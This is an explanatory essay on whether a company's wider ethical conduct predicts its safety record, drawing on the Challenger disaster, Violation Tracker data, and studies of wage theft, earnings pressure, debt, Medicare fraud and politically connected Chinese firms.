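# Does a Company's Wider Ethical Conduct Predict Its Safety Performance?

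## What would it mean for a company's wider conduct to predict its safety?

Regulators, insurers and investors often have to judge how safely a company will operate before anything has gone wrong. They can look at how the company has behaved in other matters, such as whether it told the authorities the truth or kept honest accounts. Licensing laws in several industries include this idea in a fitness test, which assesses whether an applicant's honesty, competence and record make it suitable to hold a licence. The idea is also relevant to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because their safety records are still short.

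Suppose a company applies for a licence to run a chemical plant, and the regulator learns that it once misled a different agency about its workers' pay. Most people would now think an explosion at the plant more likely, and they may be right. But the regulator also needs to know how much more likely, and whether the earlier deception adds anything to what its own inspectors have already found, and intuition is little help with either question.

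### Conduct, safety and the distance between them

Safety performance means how often and how severely a company's operations or products cause physical or comparable serious harm. It does not include policies or promises. Wider conduct is the company's behaviour outside the safety matter being forecast, such as its accounting, treatment of staff, honesty with regulators, or tax, competition and environmental record. Regulatory evasion is conduct that escapes oversight by hiding facts, misleading inspectors, operating without permits or using influence to avoid enforcement. A violation is a rule breach that an authority has recorded, so the number of violations depends on inspection as well as behaviour.

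Safety can mean personal safety or process safety, and the two are easy to confuse. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170 in 2005, the company set up a panel that distinguished between them (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). Personal or occupational safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns large releases of dangerous material or energy. Handrails and training prevent falls, but preventing explosions takes sound design, inspection of pipes and vessels, working alarms, and engineers who notice corrosion early. A plant can therefore have few injuries and still be at high risk of an explosion, and BP had taken its improving injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable. So a study that finds more injured workers at dishonest companies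 doesn't show that those companies also have more explosions.

Conduct also varies, above all in how closely it is related to the accident in question. Earlier breaches of the same safety rules are the most closely related, since the same managers, budgets and equipment may still be in place. Dishonesty towards the safety regulator comes next, and it is especially important because a company that falsifies its inspection logs also corrupts the evidence on which any other forecast would depend. Misleading some other agency, as in the case of the chemical plant, is less closely related. Price-fixing and aggressive tax schemes are only remotely related, because the people responsible may work in a different building from the people who operate the equipment.

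This ordering is a reasonable guess about where a connection is likely to be strong, but each kind of conduct needs its own evidence. Evidence that repeated safety violations predict accidents would not show that tax evasion does too.

### Four meanings of "predict"

People who say that bad conduct "predicts" accidents may mean any of four things, and an invented example helps distinguish them. Suppose a regulator oversees 200 chemical plants. Another agency has caught the owners of 100 of them lying to it and has no record of misconduct by the owners of the other 100. Over ten years, 13 plants in the first group and 7 in the second have a serious toxic release.

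Lying and releases are associated here, and they would be even if every owner had lied after the release to cover it up. For the lie to predict the release in the ordinary sense, it must be discovered first. If the agency published its findings before the ten years began, the regulator could have used them to predict which plants would have releases, with better results than chance.

How much better the prediction looks depends on the figure quoted. The base rate is how common an outcome is in the whole group, here 20 plants in 200, or 10%. The relative risk is the rate in the flagged group divided by the rate in the unflagged group, here 13% over 7%, or nearly two. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged companies that go on to have the outcome, here 13%. Nearly twice the risk can sound like grounds for refusing a licence, even though 87 of the 100 flagged plants ran for ten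 years without a release. With a rarer kind of accident and the same relative risk, even more of the flagged plants would have had none.

Suppose the regulator then checks its own inspection files and finds that 80 of the 100 plants with lying owners are badly behind on maintenance, compared with 20 of the other 100. Suppose also that 15% of badly maintained plants have a release and 5% of well-maintained ones do, whoever owns them. This gives the totals above (12 plus 1 in the first group, 3 plus 4 in the second), but among plants in the same state of repair, those with lying owners are no more likely to have a release. So the lie predicts releases but adds no prediction beyond direct safety data. It would still be worth knowing about for a regulator that lacked the maintenance files or had reason to think them false.

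Lying could predict the releases without causing them. It may have caused them, because owners who hid defects also avoided being ordered to repair them. Or the two may have had a common cause, such as a shortage of cash that led owners both to cheat and to put off repairs. The forecast is the same in either case, but the remedy differs, because making a company that is short of cash more honest will not by itself mend its pipes.

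In *How Are Non-Financial and Financial Misconduct Related?*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Aneesh Raghunandan of the London School of Economics compared American companies' financial misconduct with their other offences. Companies tended to commit the two in the same year. But for offences with a quick payoff, such as deferring required maintenance or underpaying workers, financial misconduct in one year was unrelated to offences in the year before or after. Raghunandan takes this as a sign of opportunism, in which a company about to miss an earnings target manipulates its accounts and cuts costs at the same time. If he is right, last year's accounting fraud would be a poor guide to this year's skipped maintenance, however strong the same-year association. Environmental violations, by contrast, tended to follow financial misconduct.

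### What the records measure

Researchers can't observe conduct or safety directly, so they rely on records of each. Those records contain detection bias, a distortion that arises because authorities, journalists and others inspect, report on or investigate some companies more than others.

Fines are the most common measure of conduct, but they depend on enforcement policy as well as behaviour. Phil Mattera (2026) noted in *The Trump Administration Discovers Money Laundering* that US authorities announced no resolved cases against banks for weak money-laundering controls in 2025. In the second half of 2026 they fined UBS $125 million and Bank of America $1.2 billion. American banks probably did have weak controls in 2025. Mattera (2026) also reported, in *The Coming Regulatory Showdown*, that the penalties the US securities regulator imposed for investor-protection violations in its latest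 reporting year were the lowest in 18 years, which does not show that firms had become more honest.

Fines can also result from the very accident that a researcher wants to predict. In May 2026 a fatal chemical tank implosion occurred at a paper mill in Longview, Washington. In November the state fined the mill about $10 million, the largest penalty its labour regulators had ever issued against a corporation in a single case (Neumann, 2026, *Longview paper mill slapped with $10M in state fines*). After Texas City, federal inspectors fined BP more than $21 million (US Department of Energy, 2007). A study that only compared each company's fines with its deaths would count such disasters twice, as bad conduct and as bad safety, and so would find a strong correlation.

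The dates of enforcement cases cause a related problem. Raghunandan notes that the US workplace safety agency might conduct almost 40,000 investigations a year, while the securities regulator conducts about 1,000. The regulator's cases also take far longer because they usually depend on intent. A company that cheats its investors and endangers its workers in the same year will therefore almost always be caught for endangering its workers first. Even within one agency, the date on a case can mislead. Bloomberg Law's *Wage-Hour Penalties Surge by Millions as DOL Closes Fewer Cases* found that many of the Labor Department's wage cases dated 2025 came from findings in earlier years.

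Occupational safety is usually measured by recorded injuries, which depend on employers writing them down. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which runs the national survey of workplace injuries, found that the survey missed some but could not determine how many. Because some companies underreport more than others, the undercount can distort comparisons between them. Safety News Alert's *Which companies under report injuries* reports researchers' warning that these differences make it harder to identify the workers at greatest risk. The researchers suggested that employers reward finding hazards instead of low injury rates.

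Other measures of safety also have flaws. Deaths are hard to hide, but they are so rare that most companies have none in a given year, and a single accident can decide where a company ranks. A recall may show that a manufacturer made a dangerous product, or that it looked for defects that a less careful rival left in use. Incident counts depend on whether staff feel free to report. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal body that investigated Texas City, called on BP's executives to improve incident reporting. Success might well have meant that BP recorded more incidents even as it became safer.

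These distortions work in different directions. A large, well-known company that attracts many inspectors will have more recorded violations and more recorded injuries even if its conduct is ordinary, which exaggerates the link between conduct and safety. But a company willing to deceive one agency may also be willing to leave injuries out of its own log. It then looks safer than it is, which conceals the link. Without some check on the reporting, such as hospital records or deaths, researchers cannot tell which effect is larger.

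A clean record is harder to interpret than a bad one. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025), a formal model of inspection, distinguishes three outcomes that the public may see: no audit, an audit that finds nothing, and a detected violation. A list of penalties shows only detected violations, so a company missing from it may have passed an audit or never had one. Even an audit that finds nothing does not prove compliance, because inspectors sometimes miss violations, both in the model and in practice.

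The amount of corporate misconduct that goes unseen may be very large. Soltes (2018), in *The Frequency of Corporate Misconduct*, examined the confidential records of several large multinationals and found, on average, more than two internally substantiated cases of financial misconduct per company per week. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Study Finds Major Corporations Engage in Wrongdoing Twice A Week* compared this with public enforcement figures, which would suggest about one case every four years and four months. A few multinationals cannot represent all companies, but the gap is so wide that the public record looks more like a list of the cases outsiders discovered than a sample of all misconduct.

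Smaller companies may escape notice. In *No Data Is Not No Risk*, Iwata, Laurmaa and Hisano (2026) used a commercial database in which about two-thirds of the companies had no recorded incident since 2007, and coverage varied with size, country and sector. They treated those companies as unknown rather than clean, and used data up to 2024, including the records of subsidiaries and other linked firms, to rank nearly 300,000 companies by their risk of an incident in 2025. The ranking was informative even for companies with no earlier record. However, they were predicting recorded incidents, which about 9% of the companies had in 2025, so a low score counted as correct even if a company misbehaved that year without anyone noticing.

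### Violation Tracker

Much of the American research relies on one database, Violation Tracker, which the non-profit Good Jobs First compiles. It contains more than 600,000 cases since 2000 in which companies and large non-profits paid penalties for almost every sort of misconduct, from unpaid overtime to toxic waste. Its breadth appeals to researchers. Good Jobs First's *User Guide* describes data from more than 400 federal, state and local agencies, sorted into common categories and linked to more than 3,000 parent companies, so a researcher can compare a company's pollution fines with its wage offences without searching each agency's records separately.

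The database excludes penalties below $5,000 and cases with no fine. It therefore misses much of the work of the Food and Drug Administration, which generally makes companies stop selling a dangerous product instead of fining them. It also assigns each case primarily to the company's current parent, even if a different company owned the business when the penalty came. That is sensible for a journalist asking who is answerable today, but it can mislead a forecaster, because a careful company that buys a careless one inherits its past penalties. Since 2022, paying subscribers have been able to see who the parent was when the penalty was announced.

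Adding up penalties also requires care. Mattera reports that one US banking regulator fined Bank of America $750 million in 2026, and that the Treasury's financial-crimes unit deducted that sum from its own $1.2 billion penalty. Adding the two would overstate the total by more than half. Good Jobs First adjusts company totals for such duplicates. Bundling is harder to correct, because one entry may cover many separate breaches that an agency settled together.

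In *Exploring corporate violations through public data*, Oberheim, Davies and colleagues (2025) tested how far the database and its British counterpart could support research on financial offences. Weak money-laundering controls made up 32% of the British cases and 2% of the American ones, while investor-protection violations made up 4% of the British cases and 68% of the American ones. Differences in what the authorities pursue could explain much of that contrast. More than 2,900 of the 3,046 British cases lacked a parent company. A newer version covers 57 more countries and territories, but GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, quoted one of the project's analysts as calling it less robust than the original.

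The most awkward limitation of Violation Tracker is that it lists only penalised companies, so by itself it cannot supply a base rate or show whether offenders have more accidents than other companies. Researchers have to find the other companies elsewhere and decide whether they are absent because they behaved well or because there were too few inspectors. Among the very largest companies, simply having a record does not distinguish one from another. Oberheim and colleagues cite a study of 50 top Fortune 500 corporations, which averaged 12 violations a year and had all offended again within five years. A regulator comparing such applicants would have to ask how many violations each had, of what kind, and for how large a business.

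## Why might dishonesty or rule-breaking elsewhere go together with accidents?

The weight a regulator should give to an applicant's past violations depends on what connects misconduct with accidents, if anything does. Several mechanisms could connect them, and several others could prevent a connection. Which mechanisms are at work affects how long past misconduct remains a useful warning of accidents and which kinds of misconduct are warnings at all.

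### How misconduct and accidents could be linked

The most familiar explanation is that managers learn from their leaders that good results excuse broken rules. Suppose executives promote a sales manager who met her targets by bribing customers. A plant manager who is behind on production might then run a reactor past its inspection date, expecting praise for the output and no questions about the missed inspection. The executives don't have to order anything unsafe for this to happen. The habit can outlast any one scandal if they stay or hire people like themselves.

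Such habits may form without much calculation. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), the sociologist Diane Vaughan reviewed research on why organisations break rules and found little support for the common view that managers weigh profits against penalties. In one analysis she cites, only two of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies showed evidence of careful weighing. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) lists gradual change among the conditions that may help people excuse their own conduct, so a company could gradually adopt practices that its managers would have refused if proposed all at once.

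A shortage of money could cause both dishonesty and accidents, as Raghunandan suspects it does at companies about to miss an earnings target. Managers short of money might falsify the accounts and also postpone repairs to the plant, so the two problems could occur together without the false accounts causing the accidents. According to Vaughan, quantitative studies have consistently found a correlation between violations and economic strain, though they cannot show what the managers were thinking.

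Weak internal controls can lead to both rule-breaking and accidents without anyone intending harm. A company that cannot match its invoices to its deliveries may also lose track of which safety valves are overdue for testing. Dividing work among many employees makes this worse, because each person's step can be legitimate while the steps together break the law, and some of those involved may never know.

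When staff are afraid to speak up, managers can miss hazards. Suppose a company dismisses an employee who reported unpaid overtime. An engineer in another department hears about it and decides not to mention a vibrating pump. Her managers take the lack of reports as good news and keep the pump running until it fails and causes an accident. The dismissal helped cause that accident, even though the overtime complaint was unrelated to the pump.

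Evading regulators can also cause accidents, because inspectors cannot order repairs to defects they never see. A company that expects no inspection may take less care.

### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

Unsafe practices can also develop among people who follow the rules. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, had warned that cold could affect the rubber seals between the booster segments and advised against launching below 53°F. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan recalls that she chose to study the launch because it looked like a typical case of misconduct, in which managers knew of the flaw and flew anyway.

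Vaughan changed her mind after finding in the archives that actions a presidential commission had called rule violations conformed to NASA's rules. She concluded that the disaster came from "mistake, not misconduct". She called the process behind it the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept as normal what they would once have treated as a warning.

At NASA, the designers had predicted no damage to the boosters, but some came back damaged. Engineers first treated each incident as an increased risk, then found a cause, fixed it and reclassified the risk as acceptable. Most flights showed no damage and the incidents seemed unrelated, so none looked like a reason to stop. Each accepted incident became part of the standard for judging the next. Concern about cost and schedule discouraged a long pause for tests, and following every procedure reassured the engineers that their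 conclusions were sound.

Senior officials were poorly placed to notice because the shuttle had 60 million component parts, and reviewers depended on what each engineering group told them about its own parts. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that size and specialisation keep information from people without anyone hiding it.

The night before the Challenger launch, 34 people at sites in three states discussed the cold forecast by teleconference, without video. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching, but they had prepared their charts in a hurry, and NASA managers found errors and challenged them harshly. Thiokol's managers then left the line to confer, overruled their engineers and recommended launching. The engineers still objected, but people at the other sites did not know this, and the engineers did not know that people elsewhere expected a cancellation. Some participants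 with useful information kept quiet out of deference, or because they had not worked on the boosters recently, so staff can evidently stay silent without anyone threatening them.

After the disaster, two investigators who were not engineers plotted booster damage against temperature for all the launches and found a clear relationship. The engineers already had the data but had never made that chart.

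The verdict of "mistake" is debatable, because managers chose to keep flying a design whose behaviour they did not fully understand, and overruling worried engineers can be wrong even when the rules permit it. Either way, a forecaster would have found the trouble with the boosters by plotting damage against temperature, not by searching for broken rules. Another seven people died in 2003, when the shuttle Columbia broke apart on re-entry after foam from its fuel tank had struck its wing. The investigators' findings were similar to those about Challenger, so an unsafe culture can evidently last for many years without being dishonest.

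### Why the two might come apart

Structural secrecy is also a reason to doubt that misconduct spreads between departments. If the people running a chemical plant rarely meet its sales staff, bribery in the sales office may not affect how they run the plant. Departments have their own managers, professional standards and ideas of what is shameful, so an engineer who files false expense claims may still refuse to approve an untested valve.

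Moral licensing is the theory that a good deed can make people feel entitled to a later bad one. Executives who have given generously to charity may see themselves as decent people, and so give themselves the benefit of the doubt when a safety decision is unclear. But good deeds can also encourage more good deeds, because people like to act consistently with their self-image. Psychologists have suggested that licensing is more likely when it is hard to tell whether the later act is wrong, and researchers have tested this idea on product recalls. Even if the theory is right, it concerns what follows good conduct, so it gives no reason to think that a company with a bad record is safe.

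Punishment could weaken the link by leading to reform. After a large fine, a company might replace its managers and hire compliance staff, so that by the time a regulator reads about the offence, it no longer reflects how the company is run. This does happen, but the research that Vaughan reviewed gives little reason to assume it. One study of corporate repeat offenders found only weak support for deterrence. Another followed white-collar offenders for more than ten years and found that prison did not deter them. Threatening regulation sometimes reduced compliance. However, these studies measured further offences rather than accidents, and a new owner might change a company that a fine would not.

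Finally, some accidents come from ignorance. Honest people can store two chemicals together because they don't know that the chemicals react. The more accidents happen this way, the less any measure of honesty can predict them.

### What children's honesty suggests about companies

The classic evidence on whether dishonesty carries over from one setting to another comes from American schoolchildren. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested 10,865 pupils for about four hours each to see whether they would cheat, lie or steal, according to Fairchild's (2006) dissertation on their work. In one test, pupils answered vocabulary questions and handed in their papers, which the researchers secretly copied. The researchers later returned the originals with an answer key and had pupils mark their own work, so any changed answer showed cheating. In another test, the researchers gave each child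 a box of puzzles containing a dime and checked which boxes came back without it.

Hartshorne and May concluded in *Studies in Deceit* (1928) that honesty was not a single trait, because the correlation between a child's behaviour in any two situations was only about 0.2. If half the children cheat in each situation, a correlation of 0.2 means that 60% of those who cheat in the first also cheat in the second, compared with 40% of those who don't. A teacher who used the first situation to predict who would cheat in the second would be wrong about 40% of the children, compared with 50% by guessing.

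Hartshorne and May argued that a child's conduct depended more on circumstances than on anything within the child. Supervision was one such circumstance. Time reported that in an earlier test by May of 245 pupils at a Manhattan school, 3% cheated under close supervision by teachers, and they did so when the teachers left or stopped paying attention.

More recent work finds that dishonesty is steadier across similar situations. Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues tested 1,916 people three times, up to three years apart, on tasks in which people could gain by lying and nobody could prove that a particular person had lied. People who were dishonest in one task were likely to be dishonest in the others. But in the Max Planck Society's *Once a Liar, always a Liar?* (2025), Thielmann warns against generalising too readily from one situation to another. These findings are compatible with the earlier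 ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) distinguishes stability, which is behaving the same way in similar situations over time, from consistency across different situations. Philosophers who doubt that most people have broad virtues or vices generally accept that behaviour is stable but dispute that it is consistent.

If companies are similar, a history of lying to safety inspectors should predict future lies to them much better than a history of price-fixing does. A long record should also give a regulator a better guide than a single offence. If every pair of acts correlates at 0.2, the average of ten acts correlates at about 0.38 with the next one, but the correlation would not rise above about 0.45 however long the record. The link to accidents should be weaker still, because an accident need not involve dishonesty.

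A company may be less consistent than a child, because it consists of many people, who come and go. But companies choose their staff and staff choose their employers, whereas children rarely choose their classmates. In experiments with 2,124 people, described in *Selection effects on dishonest behavior* (2021), Houdek, Bahník and colleagues let participants choose between two similar tasks, only one of which allowed cheating. Those who chose that task reported higher scores. A company that rewards cheating may likewise gather people who are comfortable with it, in the plant as well as in the sales office. Even Hartshorne and May found differences between groups, with less cheating at the progressive schools they tested than at most conventional ones. Their work is a good reason not to assume that a company caught in one lie is dishonest throughout, but only data on companies can show how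 strong the connection is.

### What each mechanism predicts

Timing can help to separate a lasting culture from passing pressure. Suppose a company's misconduct and its accidents both depend on a lasting part, such as culture, and a passing part, such as a shortage of cash, plus luck. Let *L* and *P* stand for how much companies differ in each part, and let *r* be the fraction of the pressure that carries over from one year to the next. If the two parts are independent, then the covariance (a measure of how far two things vary together) between misconduct this year and accidents *k* years later is

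*L* + *r*^*k* × *P*

If *r* is one half, only about 3% of the pressure term remains after five years. By then, the link is about half as strong if culture and pressure mattered equally at the start, and almost gone if only pressure mattered. Raghunandan's test on financial misconduct uses this logic by comparing the same year with the years around it.

Like a lasting culture, an old plant or a dangerous line of business would make the link between misconduct and accidents persist, so researchers have to compare companies doing similar work. A brief cash shortage could also be mistaken for the effect of culture, because it could lead to fraud now and an explosion much later, as neglected equipment may take years to fail. One way to tell the two apart is to look at the company's conduct in the good years between. If culture is the cause, the rule-breaking should continue through those years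 instead of stopping when the financial pressure ends.

Lost oversight would link accidents only to misconduct that hides a plant's condition from safety inspectors. Falsifying pressure tests should therefore raise the risk of accidents, while hiding profits from the tax office should have no effect by this route.

| Mechanism | Pattern to expect |
|---|---|
| Leaders who tolerate rule-breaking | Misconduct comes years before accidents and continues in good times; the link weakens if the leaders go |
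| Financial pressure | Both rise and fade together, apart from delayed equipment failures |
| Weak internal controls | Honest accounting errors predict accidents as well as fraud does |
| Silenced staff | Retaliation and a lack of internal warnings come before accidents |
| Evasion of outside checks | Only evasion that affects safety inspection matters; the official record may look clean |
| Normalisation of deviance | Accepted technical anomalies come before accidents, with or without misconduct |
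| Separate departments | A plant's own record predicts better than its parent company's |
| Moral licensing | Good works come before lapses, mainly in unclear cases |
| Reform after punishment | Accidents become rarer after a penalty |
| Technical ignorance | Expertise predicts accidents better than honesty does |

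## Do companies that break other laws have worse safety records?

Few researchers have tested these mechanisms directly against accidents. Most who compare different kinds of company conduct study whether companies that mislead investors also break other laws, because both offences leave public records. Others count injuries or deaths, but usually compare them with conduct less serious than an offence, such as borrowing heavily or hiring a former mayor. The main evidence linking proven fraud to physical harm concerns doctors and other clinicians rather than companies.

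### Misleading investors and breaking other laws

In an early version of his work, Raghunandan found that financial misconduct and quick-payoff offences occur in the same year but do not follow one another. His summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog concluded that the offences reflected "actions rather than culture". The published article, *Financial misconduct and employee mistreatment* (Raghunandan, 2021), reached a different result. It focused on wage theft, which includes unpaid overtime and pay below the legal minimum, because the Labor Department's wage investigators record when each violation began and ended. Most federal agencies publish only the date on which they detected or settled a violation. The average wage theft case lasted more than two years.

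Wage theft occurred in about 9% of the 16,692 company-years in the sample, which covers large listed American companies outside finance from 2004 to 2015. A company was about 14% more likely to underpay workers in a year when its earnings matched analysts' forecasts or beat them by no more than two cents a share, as would tend to happen when a company had strained to reach a target. Companies also committed more wage theft after appeals courts in their region made executives less personally liable for it, and somewhat less after courts made executives more liable. Both results suggest that companies underpaid workers when the benefit outweighed the risk.

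Raghunandan found no overall link between wage theft and financial misconduct, but the results differed when he separated undetected from detected wage theft. Companies were nearly 45% less likely to mislead investors while they were underpaying workers unnoticed. After investigators caught them, the likelihood rose to 7.5% above its usual level. He thinks companies swap one offence for the other. Underpaying workers raises profits, so a company has less need to invent profits until the Labor Department starts watching. The estimates are fragile, because only about 4% of company-years involved financial misconduct and the 45% figure is not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

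He also repeated the test with other offences. Financial misconduct was not significantly related to detected violations of workplace safety, environmental or consumer-protection rules. He knew only when these violations were detected, not when they were committed, so he could have missed a link between the acts themselves. The earlier version of the paper had found that environmental violations tended to follow financial misconduct, but regulators should no longer rely on that finding.

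Penalties do seem to predict restatements, a milder accounting failure. A company restates its accounts when it corrects figures it has already published, whether the cause was fraud or an honest mistake. Among about 6,300 American companies between 2000 and 2019, those that paid a penalty for a non-financial violation were about 7 percentage points more likely to issue a restatement in some later year than similar companies that had not. The average likelihood was 22%. The same pattern held separately for workplace safety and environmental penalties.

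These results can differ from Raghunandan's partly because restatements include honest errors, which weak internal controls can cause. Raghunandan cites research by Altamuro, Gray and Zhang in which drug companies with weak internal controls were more likely to restate their accounts and fail inspections by the Food and Drug Administration.

The two analyses also make different comparisons, which matters more for licensing. Raghunandan compared each company with itself in other years, while the restatement figures compare different companies. Suppose one company cheats its investors and neglects its machines every year, and another never does either. Comparing the two companies would show that cheating and neglect go together, but comparing each company with itself would show no link, because neither ever changes. In terms of the earlier formula, the restatement figures include both the lasting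 part, *L*, and the passing pressure, *P*, but Raghunandan's method removes *L*.

A licensing authority also compares different companies, so it needs to know about lasting differences between them. Raghunandan's result shows only that a company that commits more of one offence in a given year doesn't reliably commit more of another that year. A persistently dishonest company could still be worse than its rivals in other ways. The restatement figures do compare different companies, matched by industry, profitability, debt and age, but not by size. Large companies attract more inspectors and have more complicated accounts, which are easier to get wrong, so size could explain at least some of the link.

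Other work is similarly mixed. *On dimensions of corporate misbehavior* (Horne, 2018) examined 187 cases of misconduct, mostly against customers and the public. Companies were generally more likely to misrepresent their finances during the misconduct. But those that had wronged people they dealt with directly, such as customers or employees, had fewer control weaknesses and faced fewer enforcement actions by the securities regulator.

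Raghunandan's own evidence suggests that "actions rather than culture" is too simple an explanation, because culture and pressure may also work together. He found that almost all the extra wage theft in years of tight earnings targets came from companies with a recent record of other violations. Companies without such a record hardly changed how they paid people when they faced the same targets.

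None of this concerns accidents, however. A restatement injures nobody, and an underpaid cook may work in a perfectly safe kitchen.

### Earnings targets, debt and injuries

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, used the same sign of strain, earnings that only just reach analysts' forecasts, but compared it with injuries. They studied 35,350 yearly records from individual workplaces at 868 companies between 2002 and 2011, according to MetroForensics (2017). OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* reports that about one worker in 24 was injured each year at companies that met or just beat forecasts, compared with one in 27 at other companies.

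Caskey and Ozel's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) offers two explanations for the gap of roughly 12%. Among companies that just reached forecasts, injuries were higher where managers had cut discretionary spending, which can include training and supervision, and where each employee produced more, which suggests faster work or longer hours. The gap was smaller where injuries had worse consequences for managers: in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries raised compensation costs more, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk.

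A 12% gap in injury rates does little to help a regulator decide which companies to inspect. In Raghunandan's sample, companies narrowly met their forecasts in 23.5% of company-years. If that share also held here, and every workforce were the same size, inspecting only those companies would cover 23.5% of workers and about 26% of injuries.

Barely meeting a forecast is legal, and many companies do it without cheating anyone, so the result is more about pressure than dishonesty. If the same managers also underreport injuries, the true gap in injuries is wider than the reported one.

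Analysts add pressure, but they may also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) reports fewer injuries at companies with more analysts following them, especially where internal governance was weak, and attributes this to outside monitoring. A company can benefit from this monitoring and still cut corners in a quarter when its earnings per share are a cent short of analysts' forecasts.

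Borrowing is even further from misconduct, but it helps test whether a shortage of money makes workplaces dangerous. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) compared each workplace with itself over time, using 43,721 yearly injury records from the workplaces of 2,251 American companies between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt rose by an amount equal to 22% of its assets, injuries the next year were 5.6% higher, and injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day were 6.5% higher. Injuries in one year were unrelated to the company's debt in later years, so the cost of accidents probably did not cause the borrowing.

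Companies that borrow heavily may still differ in other ways, so Cohn and Wardlaw also looked at three events that changed how much cash companies had:

- In 2004, a tax holiday let companies bring foreign profits home cheaply.
- In 2007 and 2008, the credit crisis hurt companies whose debts happened to fall due.
- Throughout the period, oil prices changed how much money oil companies could spend on their other businesses.

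Injuries generally fell when companies gained cash and rose when they lost it. The oil test covers only 150 workplaces at 19 companies, and the researchers caution against treating the debt result as strong evidence of cause. But the three events affected largely different companies, so some other factor is unlikely to have produced the same pattern each time.

A later study of a different kind of pressure supports this. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that safety worsened after companies broke the terms of their loans and creditors gained more control, and links the decline to pressure to cut costs.

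Safety can also get worse when business is good. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) found that rising metal prices increased both injuries and breaches of safety rules at American metal mines. A mine loses more money by stopping work for a repair when its ore is worth more. Extra cash reduced injuries when it came without this incentive to keep working. Regulators therefore can't assume that a profitable company has no incentive to rush.

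Violation records may miss these dangers. Cohn and Wardlaw cite an older study by Filer and Golbe in which companies with more debt had *fewer* safety violations. That study had a small sample and did not compare companies with themselves over time. Still, a company could save money in ways that hurt people without breaking a rule that inspectors check. For example, it might give new workers less supervision, which would increase its injuries but not its violations.

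Most of the injuries in this research are strains, falls and cuts, so the findings are stronger evidence about occupational safety than about explosions. But Cohn and Wardlaw cite research on airlines, by Rose and by Dionne and colleagues, in which carriers with lower operating margins were more likely to have serious accidents. This suggests that financial pressure can matter for larger accidents too, at least in that industry.

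### Clinicians who defrauded Medicare

Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for older people, excludes clinicians who commit fraud, harm patients or lose their licences. *Association Between Treatment by Fraud and Abuse Perpetrators and Health Outcomes* (2019) identified excluded clinicians from the December 2018 list. It compared 8,204 patients who first saw one of them in 2013, before the clinician was excluded, with 296,298 patients of other clinicians. The table gives the differences, adjusted for patients' risks.

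| Reason for later exclusion | Share of the 8,204 patients | Extra deaths, 2013–2015 (percentage points) | Extra emergency hospital admissions, 2013 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 61.6% | 4.58 | 3.24 |
| Patient harm | 14.1% | 3.34 | 9.34 |
| Revoked licence | 24.3% | 3.33 | 9.28 |

Patients died more often even when the clinician's recorded offence was financial. The estimates are too uncertain to show that fraud was linked to a larger increase in deaths than patient harm was, since the plausible range for fraud is about 2 to 7 points. The increase in emergency admissions among the fraud group's patients is barely distinguishable from zero.

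Excluded clinicians also had more vulnerable patients. About 35% were also eligible for Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, compared with 22% of other clinicians' patients. And 27% were disabled and under 65, compared with 19%. The researchers adjusted for recorded differences, but insurance records may not show how isolated patients are, and a dishonest clinician might look for isolated patients who are unlikely to question a bill.

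The order of events also limits what the figures can prove. For clinicians excluded for patient harm, the deaths may have led to the exclusion, just as a fine can follow the accident that a researcher wants to predict. This is less of a problem for the fraud group, although the 2018 exclusion list was not available in 2013. The study shows that financial fraud and poor outcomes occurred among the same clinicians, but it does not test whether patients are at greater risk when treated by a clinician already known to have committed fraud.

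A connection between lawbreaking and poor safety is also more likely to show up in medicine, because the person who sends the bill often treats the patient. Some fraud is itself dangerous, since a clinician who bills for needless treatment may actually give it. The evidence about clinicians applies better to a small contractor whose owner both keeps the books and supervises the site than to a large chemical company, where the accountants who falsify the earnings don't operate the reactor.

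### Political connections and deaths in China

A company with political influence may not receive the usual safety inspections. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) studied listed Chinese companies in mining, chemicals, metals, construction and related industries from 2008 to 2013. It counted a company as connected if one of its top executives had been mayor or vice-mayor of the city where the company was located, or had held a government post of at least that rank. The data include 1,475 company-years and 1,332 deaths at work.

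Connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year for every 1,000 employees (about one in 12,000), while the others had 0.024 (about one in 42,000). Connected companies were also larger, had more state ownership and were especially common in construction and coal. After adjusting for such differences, Fisman and Wang estimated that connected companies had two to three times the death rate of the others. In the abstract of their 2013 draft, they had put it at five times, so the size of the difference is less certain than its direction.

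Dangerous companies might be more likely to hire former officials, so Fisman and Wang looked at companies that gained or lost a connected executive during the period. They found that the same company had a higher death rate when it was connected. They recorded connections at the start of each year, so the executive was already there before the deaths. A company could still have hired a former mayor because it expected trouble from a risky new project. But investors would then have been less surprised by an accident, and connected companies' shares actually fell over 8% more than other companies' in the 30 trading days after one.

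Connected companies may also find it easier to hide deaths, which would make the true gap larger. Accidents that kill three or more people are harder to hide, and they were more than three times as common at connected companies. Unconnected companies had such an accident in 2.7% of company-years, so even connected companies had none in roughly nine years out of ten.

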